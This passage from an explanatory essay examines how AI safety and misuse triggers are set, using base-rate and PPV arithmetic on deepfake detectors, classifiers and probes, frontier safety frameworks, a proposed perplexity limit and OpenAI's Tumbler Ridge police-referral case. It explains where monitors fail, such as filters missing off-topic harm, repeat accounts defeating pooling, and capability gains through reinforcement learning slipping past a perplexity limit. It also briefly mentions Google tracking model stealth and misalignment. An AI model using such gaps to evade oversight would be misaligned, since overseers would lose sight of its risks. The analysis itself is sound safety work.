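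Even independent sensors can agree by coincidence. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the false alerts could have ended worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time. It had launched four from submarines in a training exercise 11 weeks before the chip failed. Cross-checking also takes time, because radars detect a missile some minutes after satellites do. Submarine-launched missiles could arrive in much less than the 30 minutes that land-based ones needed.

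### When several detectors are worse than one

Software that detects AI-generated images often combines several detectors. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested their own combination on 2,000 pictures of faces, half of them real. Three detectors produced five scores, and another model combined these into one verdict. The combination was right 94.7% of the time, the same as its best single detector, but the two made different errors.

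| | Best single detector | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| Fake images flagged | 90.1% | 96.0% |
| Real images flagged | 0.7% | 6.6% |
| PPV if 1 image in 100 is fake | 56.5% | 12.8% |
| PPV if 1 image in 1,000 is fake | 11.4% | 1.4% |

The combination caught more fakes, but its false-positive rate was 9.4 times as high. Shared errors only partly explain this. The team had trained the combining model on a different collection of images, and when they retrained it on faces, it was right 98% of the time. But its false-positive rate was still about 2%, so if 1 image in 1,000 were fake, only 4.7% of its alarms at the same default trigger would be true.

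The study also found errors that the detectors shared. Three of the five scores came from versions of one detector, and removing two of those versions did not change how well the combination separated real images from fake ones. When the team tested a one-pixel image, all three versions failed because they prepare images in the same way. A fourth score was also missing. The only detector still working gave a 2% chance that the image was fake, but the combination reported 99.85%. Singh and colleagues recommend giving no verdict unless detectors of at least two different designs have produced scores.

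None of the detectors did clearly better than chance on a second test set of 80 screenshots. The real and fake faces in the first set had been saved with different amounts of compression, and screenshots would erase that difference. If several detectors had relied on it, they would all have failed together, but 80 images are too few to tell whether that happened.

How the scores are combined also matters. If one detector's alarm is enough, the combined system raises every false alarm that any of its detectors raises. When Singh and colleagues tried such a rule, accuracy fell to 72% because one detector had flagged 396 of the 1,000 real faces. Requiring agreement reduces false alarms. In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026), requiring two detectors to agree cut the false-positive rate from 28% to 2%. But when the two detectors were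 the pair that differed most, they caught only 7.5% of fakes, because one of them caught only 9.5% on its own.

Anthropic's classifiers are a more encouraging case. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe, which works from Claude's internal numbers, with classifiers that work from the text. The probe's scores matched those of a separate classifier less closely than two separate classifiers matched each other. Averaging the probe with a classifier also stopped more harmful answers than averaging the two classifiers, at the same flag rate. The probe and a classifier are therefore more like the satellite and the radar than like two screens fed by one computer.

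### Watching the likelier cases

An operator can also apply the same indicator only to cases in which the event is more common. OpenAI does this in some of its safeguards, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast classifier picks out conversations about high-risk subjects such as biology, and only those get a closer check.

Suppose such a filter picks out 1% of conversations, including 80% of the harmful ones. The next table shows the result of applying this filter to the misuse classifier from the first section.

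| Classifier reads | Harmful conversations caught | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 conversations | 99 of 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
| The 10,000 that the filter picks | 79 of 100 | 99 | 44% |
| The same 10,000, if it errs ten times as often on them | 79 of 100 | 992 | 7% |

The last row is probably more realistic, because harmless questions about a dangerous subject look more like harmful ones than ordinary chat does. Google DeepMind's probe flagged harmless security questions about ten times as often as ordinary prompts. The filter also misses every harmful conversation that doesn't appear to be about the subject.

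An operator can give the less likely cases less attention instead of ignoring them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish screening trial that did this. Software rated each scan, and two radiologists read the high-risk ones while one read the others.

Pooling signals by account works when the same person causes harm repeatedly. Suppose 1 account in 10,000 belongs to someone who misuses the model, every account sends 20 messages, and the classifier flags 30% of a misuser's messages and 1% of anyone else's.

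| Flags needed for an alarm | Misusers caught | Other accounts flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 18.2% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 99.2% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 96.5% | 0.10% | 9% |
| 4 | 89.3% | 0.004% | 68% |

This again assumes that errors are independent, in this case between messages from the same person. But a toxicologist may set off the classifier every week for the same innocent reason. If 1 account in 1,000 belongs to such a specialist, and the classifier flags 10% of a specialist's messages, the PPV in the bottom row falls from 68% to 34%. Pooling also fails against someone who needs only one answer or who opens a new account for each question.

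### A better instrument

The Swedish trial compared AI-supported reading of breast scans with the standard method, in which two radiologists read every scan. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of the two methods.

| | With AI | Without AI |
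|---|---|---|
| Cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that screening missed, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The software also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists, who had less reading to do. The difference in the last row could easily be chance. Among the women called back for more tests, 338 of 1,110 had cancer in the AI group and 262 of 1,027 in the other, so the PPV was about 30% with AI and 26% without. The number of false alarms was nearly the same, at 772 with AI and 765 without. The trial therefore shows a clear gain in the number of cancers found and a small gain in the reliability of each alarm. If the software had instead halved the false alarms while finding 338 cancers, the PPV would have been 47%.

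Anthropic's system made fewer errors of both kinds when its developers had a single classifier read each answer together with the question. This classifier had about half as many serious gaps as the rebuilt older design and flagged about half as often, but it used 50% more computing.

Nobody can run a trial like the Swedish one for AI catastrophes, because they are too rare. The Swedish trial worked because about 775 of the women, roughly 7 in 1,000, had cancer. If the disease were a thousand times rarer, a trial of the same size would on average contain less than one case.

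### Measuring a tiny false-positive rate

A developer who has reduced false alarms still has to show how rare they now are. A test set made up mostly of harmful cases is almost no help, as *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) argues. When 99 of every 100 test cases are harmful, a detector that catches all the harmful ones has a PPV of 99.99% if it flags 1% of harmless cases, and 99.5% if it flags half.

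Error rates can also change with the mix of cases, at least for human judges. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, radiologists judged 758 scans, half of them from women with cancer. Radiologists had raised false alarms on 6 of the 379 healthy women in ordinary screening, but in the study, without AI support, they raised 124 false alarms on the same women.

To show with 95% confidence that an alarm's false-positive rate is below f, a tester needs about 3 / f harmless cases without a single false alarm. If the rate were f, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n harmless cases would be (1 − f)^n. When f is small, this is about e^(−n × f), which falls to 5% when n × f is about 3.

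| Rate to confirm | Harmless cases needed, with no false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

Tuzhykov's more cautious method, from the second section, would require about 3.8 million cases in the last row. Small tests leave wide margins of error. Singh and colleagues' best detector flagged 7 of 1,000 real faces, a false-positive rate of 0.7%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.4%. If 1 image in 100 is fake, the detector's PPV could range from about 39% to 73%.

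An alarm that requires two checks to agree, each with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, has a combined rate of 1 in 1,000,000 only if the checks' false alarms are independent. Confirming each check's rate takes only 3,000 harmless cases, but confirming independence is as hard as confirming the combined rate directly. If one in ten of the first check's false alarms also triggered the second, the combined rate would be 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher, yet a test on 3,000 cases would still show no joint false alarm about 74% of the time. Collecting 3,000 of the first check's false alarms to test the second on would take about 3 million harmless cases.

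The developer of a message classifier can find 3 million cases in ordinary traffic. Reviewers need to read only the flagged cases, because an unflagged case can't be a false alarm, but they must still judge correctly which flags were true. No comparable supply of cases exists for tests of models. Even if 200 models known to be safe all passed a test, that would show only that its false-positive rate is below about 1.5%. Confirming the 0.1% rate that a weekly indicator needs to keep false alarms rare would take 3,000 harmless weeks, or about 58 years.

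## How do AI companies set their triggers?

AI companies set triggers for models, such as a test result that calls for stronger safeguards, and for users, such as a conversation alarming enough to report to the police. They describe their responses in some detail but publish very few of the numbers that would show whether a trigger is in the right place, such as how much harm a false alarm does or what share of alarms are true.

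### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, applies the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) to its most advanced models. Version 3.1, from 17 April, centres on Critical Capability Levels, which are abilities that could lead to severe harm if the company added no protection. They cover large-scale manipulation, help with cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI research that could weaken society's ability to manage AI. To define a level, staff work out the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so.

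Google also defines an alert threshold for each critical level. The alert should go off if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google may base the alert on test results, expert judgement or other information. The company assesses a new frontier model before its first release, but assesses later versions fully only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the case that the risk is acceptable.

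The gap between the alert and critical levels is a safety buffer. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 80% of a set of hacking tasks, new versions gain 5 percentage points a month, and the company runs a full assessment every four months. The alert threshold has to be 60% or lower. If progress doubles to 10 points a month, the company has to lower the threshold to 40% or test every two months. Google allows for both adjustments, but neither would help much against a jump like the one AISI measured in OpenAI's models.

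With such a buffer, many alerts will concern models that are not yet dangerous. That is acceptable because the first response is only a review, which takes some staff time at Google. Staff assess how close the model is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and write a response plan. Most plans add protection, such as better security against theft of the model or closer monitoring of its users. At that stage, a false alarm also inconveniences users, because the model may refuse some of their harmless requests.

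If the model turns out to be far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold, which makes sense when the test overstated the danger. But a company that raised the threshold after every early alert would eventually have no buffer left before the critical level.

Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks that appear at lower levels of ability. They cover weapons, AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend). One of them concerns a model's stealth and its awareness of its own situation. Google tests how close models are to these levels and matches its safeguards to the smaller risk, but it defines alert thresholds only for the critical levels.

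Google can still release a model that has reached a critical level if it judges that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. In making that judgment, it considers what other companies' public models can do. If they are equally capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. In the formula for the action threshold, C / (e × L), a rival model with few safeguards lowers e, the share of the loss that safeguards prevent. If e falls from 50% to 5%, the danger has to be ten times as likely to justify the same safeguards. If every company reasons this way, the industry as a whole could end up with weak safeguards, even if each company's reasoning is correct.

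Google's rules for alerts and acceptable risk contain no test score, probability or cost ratio. The company acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

### Acting when a danger can't be ruled out

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to act as though a model had reached a dangerous level of capability unless it could show that the model was below that level. Anthropic applied this rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. It therefore tightened security around the model and added classifiers that block dangerous answers about such weapons.

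Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment after, among other triggers, a fourfold rise in effective computing power, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. But it gave no number for when a danger counted as ruled out. If the cutoff was a 5% chance, the company was treating a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If it was 1%, the ratio was 99. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer commits the company to pause on its own when its safeguards fall short.

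The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar structure. If a model scores above a set level on automated tests, a group of senior staff can order deeper tests or recommend safeguards. A model that reaches the "High" level must have safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must have them during development. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biology although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

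OpenAI published one input for a cost-based trigger when it defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Suppose the loss is $200 billion, and safeguards prevent half of it and cost $100 million, including the delay and the harmless requests they block. The safeguards are worthwhile if the chance of severe harm without them is above 1 in 1,000. If 1 in 50 models with the dangerous capability would lead to such harm without safeguards, the company should add them once it thinks there is a 5% chance that its model has the capability.

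So on these figures, the company can reasonably act on a danger it can't rule out, and waiting for proof would be far too slow. But only the size of the loss comes from OpenAI. The cost of the safeguards and the chance that a capable model causes harm are invented. If safeguards cost $1 billion, the 5% would become 50%.

For both companies, a false alarm means paying for safeguards that a model didn't need. It also burdens users who ask harmless questions about biology. Anthropic's newer classifiers flagged only about 1 exchange in 2,000 in their trial, so this burden is probably small for most users, though not for biologists.

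### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the team works at SaferAI, a group that assesses AI risk management. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The assessment dates from December 2025, so it doesn't cover version 3.1 of Google's policy.

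In one scheme, a company first states its risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. It then chooses measurable signs of danger, called key risk indicators, and signs that safeguards work, called key control indicators. When a risk indicator passes its threshold, the safeguards must meet a matching standard.

A stated tolerance makes it possible to calculate that standard. If the yearly chance of a disaster without safeguards is q and the company will accept at most T, safeguards must remove a share of the risk equal to

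1 − T / q.

If the tolerated risk T is 1 in 10,000 and the risk without safeguards q is 1 in 100, safeguards must remove 99% of the risk. If the next model doubles q, they must remove 99.5%.

All 12 companies scored below 25% on stating a risk tolerance. Many of their thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Risk indicators and tolerances both fall under risk analysis and evaluation, where the median score was 17%. A company that matched the industry's best practice on every criterion would score only 39% in that area, the lowest such figure for any part of the assessment, compared with 75% for governance. Copying other companies would therefore do less to improve triggers than to improve oversight.

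Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do, and a different team might have scored the same text differently. The benchmark is also demanding, because nuclear engineers can estimate failure rates from decades of operation. But a company can say how much risk it would accept without knowing a failure rate.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

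In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a trigger that all companies would share. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggested industry-wide limits based on perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called on laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

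Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the n tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

If a model gives the three tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so the alarm would go off when perplexity fell below an agreed limit.

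Perplexity has some advantages as an indicator because it takes little compute to measure, changes gradually, and doesn't require anyone to judge whether an answer was good. But companies would have to measure it on the same text, which none of their models had seen in training, and adjust for the different ways models divide text into tokens.

A limit on perplexity would also miss much of what models gain from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. This training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text.

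The limit could therefore become a worse indicator once companies had a reason to avoid it. Suppose that 90% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones are below the limit, a likelihood ratio of 3. If developers then get half of those dangerous abilities from reinforcement learning instead, only 45% of dangerous models are below the limit and the ratio falls to 1.5. A false alarm would also be more disruptive than an internal review, because it would hold back a safe model until its developer showed that its safeguards were adequate. Nobody has yet published an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is at a given perplexity, so any particular limit would be a judgement about pace rather than a calculated threshold.

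### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Staff reviewed her conversations, which involved gun violence, and banned the account, but the company didn't tell the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

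In a letter to the Canadian government signed on 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), said that reviewers had considered referring the account to the police but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was the company's threshold. But McIntyre (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* that, according to the people suing OpenAI, two employees who reviewed the account believed its user posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

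Part of the problem may have been the word "imminent". The attack came about eight months after the ban, so a reviewer who had correctly foreseen it could still have concluded that it did not meet the threshold. A rule that requires imminence will miss attacks that people plan over many months, unless someone keeps watching. The ban did little to help OpenAI keep watching, because Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which the company found only after the police had released her name.

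OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time before staff can see a risk of imminent violence, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it found the account today. She dated the work with experts to "several months ago", so at least some of the change seems to have begun before the shooting. After the shooting, the company promised further changes, including direct contacts with Canadian police and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

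OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process as of April. Automated systems flag conversations, and trained reviewers read them in context, dismiss some, ban some users, and pass the most worrying cases to investigators, who assess the risk using structured criteria. The company notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Imminence is therefore still part of the test, though with more room for judgement.

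Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to check. If that is still so, the trigger in practice depends as much on the number of reviewers as on the criteria, because reviewers can only judge the cases they reach.

### What 200 police referrals show

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. It did not say how many led to arrests or charges, which countries they went to, or how many it had made in earlier quarters.

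Without data on outcomes, nobody outside the company can calculate the PPV, but the flag-rate ceiling gives a rough upper limit. If 20 ChatGPT users in that quarter were planning an attack on the scale of Tumbler Ridge, at most about 10% of 200 referrals could have concerned one of them. The share could be much higher if any serious violence, including threats within a family, counts as a true alarm.

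Even a list of outcomes would not always show which referrals were correct, because no attack follows either when police stop someone who would have attacked or when they visit someone who would never have attacked. Evidence that police find afterwards, such as weapons or a written plan, can separate some of these cases. A count of correct referrals would also leave out the attackers OpenAI failed to refer.

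The outcome of a referral can be unclear. OpenAI passed information to the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, and the FBI forwarded it to the Brazilian government. The authorities accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. They held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the child's life or seriously harmed an innocent man. OpenAI linked to a report of the case as evidence that referrals work.

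### Should OpenAI refer more people to the police?

The case for a lower trigger is that a missed attack is much worse than a needless police visit. If each referral has a 50% chance of preventing an attack that would otherwise kill eight people, the action threshold depends on what the police do with the referral. The costs in the next table are invented and include the harm to the person referred.

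| What the police do | Cost per referral | Threshold at $1 million per life | Threshold at $10 million per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check their records | $2,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Visit and interview | $20,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Detain for several weeks | $500,000 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 80 |

A police visit can be worthwhile even if 199 out of 200 turn out to be unnecessary. But OpenAI decides only whether to refer a case, not how the police respond. It may expect a short conversation at the door and instead set off weeks of detention in a country whose police it doesn't know.

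One missed case doesn't show that the trigger was too high, because that also depends on how many similar accounts the company chose not to refer to the police. OpenAI has not published that number. For illustration, suppose it bans 10,000 accounts a quarter for violent content, and the owners of two of them would go on to attack. Suppose also that reviewers recommend calling the police about half of the future attackers and 1% of the others.

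| Rule | Referrals | Future attackers referred | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer every banned account | 10,000 | 2 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Refer when reviewers recommend it | 101 | 1 | 1 in 101 |

If the police visit everyone referred to them, following the reviewers' advice is worthwhile at both values of life, but referring every banned account is not worthwhile at either. So if the claim about the two employees is true, the strongest criticism of OpenAI is that managers discarded good evidence. That criticism can be right even if the trigger for everyone else shouldn't be much lower.

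The first argument against a lower trigger is privacy. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and many mention violence because they are writing fiction, following the news or frightened by something. If users expect OpenAI to call the police, some who are struggling with violent thoughts may stop talking about them and miss a chance to be steered towards help. Neither table includes this harm, because it affects people OpenAI never refers. Anyone the company refers by mistake may face questioning, a police record or worse, and may never find out why.

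OpenAI has also added responses that are much milder than a police visit. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. The company can justify these steps at a much lower probability of violence, because wrongly pausing an account does much less harm than a wrongful arrest. But Van Rootselaar's second account suggests that these steps will not stop a determined person.

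### British Columbia's lawsuit

British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused. Its lawyers wrote that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). That is a claim about e, the share of such attacks that a call prevents, and no court has tested it. The province wants money for the town's recovery and an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*).

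On 18 November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits over the shooting, including the province's. It argues that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

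On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release on 8 December of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT, except those about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The logs should help outsiders judge how strong the warning signs were. OpenAI had fought to keep them sealed. It is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

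The outcome of the case could change where companies set their triggers, regardless of where they should be. If the judge finds a duty to warn, a missed attack will cost AI companies far more, while most of the harm from false alarms will still fall on the people they refer by mistake. Companies would then have a reason to refer too many people, much as Italian officials had a reason to evacuate too readily after the L'Aquila convictions. If OpenAI wins, companies will face less legal pressure to refer anyone, though public opinion and their own conscience could still push them to.

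### Which triggers follow from stated costs?

None of these triggers follows from costs that a company has stated. Some companies have published part of what the calculation needs.

| Trigger | Published number | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's alert thresholds | None in its rules for alerts | Probability of harm and cost of each error |
| Google DeepMind's cyberattack probes | Weights on the two error rates | Share of prompts that are attacks |
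| Anthropic's 2025 rule on dangers it can't rule out | Fourfold rise in computing power, for retesting | Probability that counts as ruled out |
| OpenAI's "High" level, 2025 | Size of a severe harm | Cost of safeguards and probability of harm |
| Perplexity limit | No agreed limit yet | Link between perplexity and danger |
| OpenAI's police referrals | Over 200 in one quarter | Outcomes and the cost of a false alarm |

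The cyberattack probes come closest to supplying the missing numbers, because a reader who knew how common attacks are could use the weights to work out the ratio of the loss from a missed attack to the loss from a false alarm. The missing numbers may not change the decision much for the model triggers, because safeguards that inconvenience few users are worth adding across a wide range of probabilities and losses. They matter more for police referrals, where the right decision can depend on whether the police talk to the person or jail them.

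Companies have reasons to leave numbers out of their triggers. Any figure for the probability of a catastrophe would be hard to defend, and it is much easier to show that a company broke a promise to act at a risk of 1 in 1,000 than a promise to act when risk is no longer "acceptable". California can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million for violating the framework it published, and Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

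The number of true referrals is easier to supply because it only requires following up past cases. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. Rijo points out that the company has not committed to publishing referral counts by country or the number of accounts it bans. With those figures, the outcomes of the referrals, and a count of known attackers whom the company had flagged but not referred, outsiders could begin to estimate the PPV and sensitivity of its trigger.
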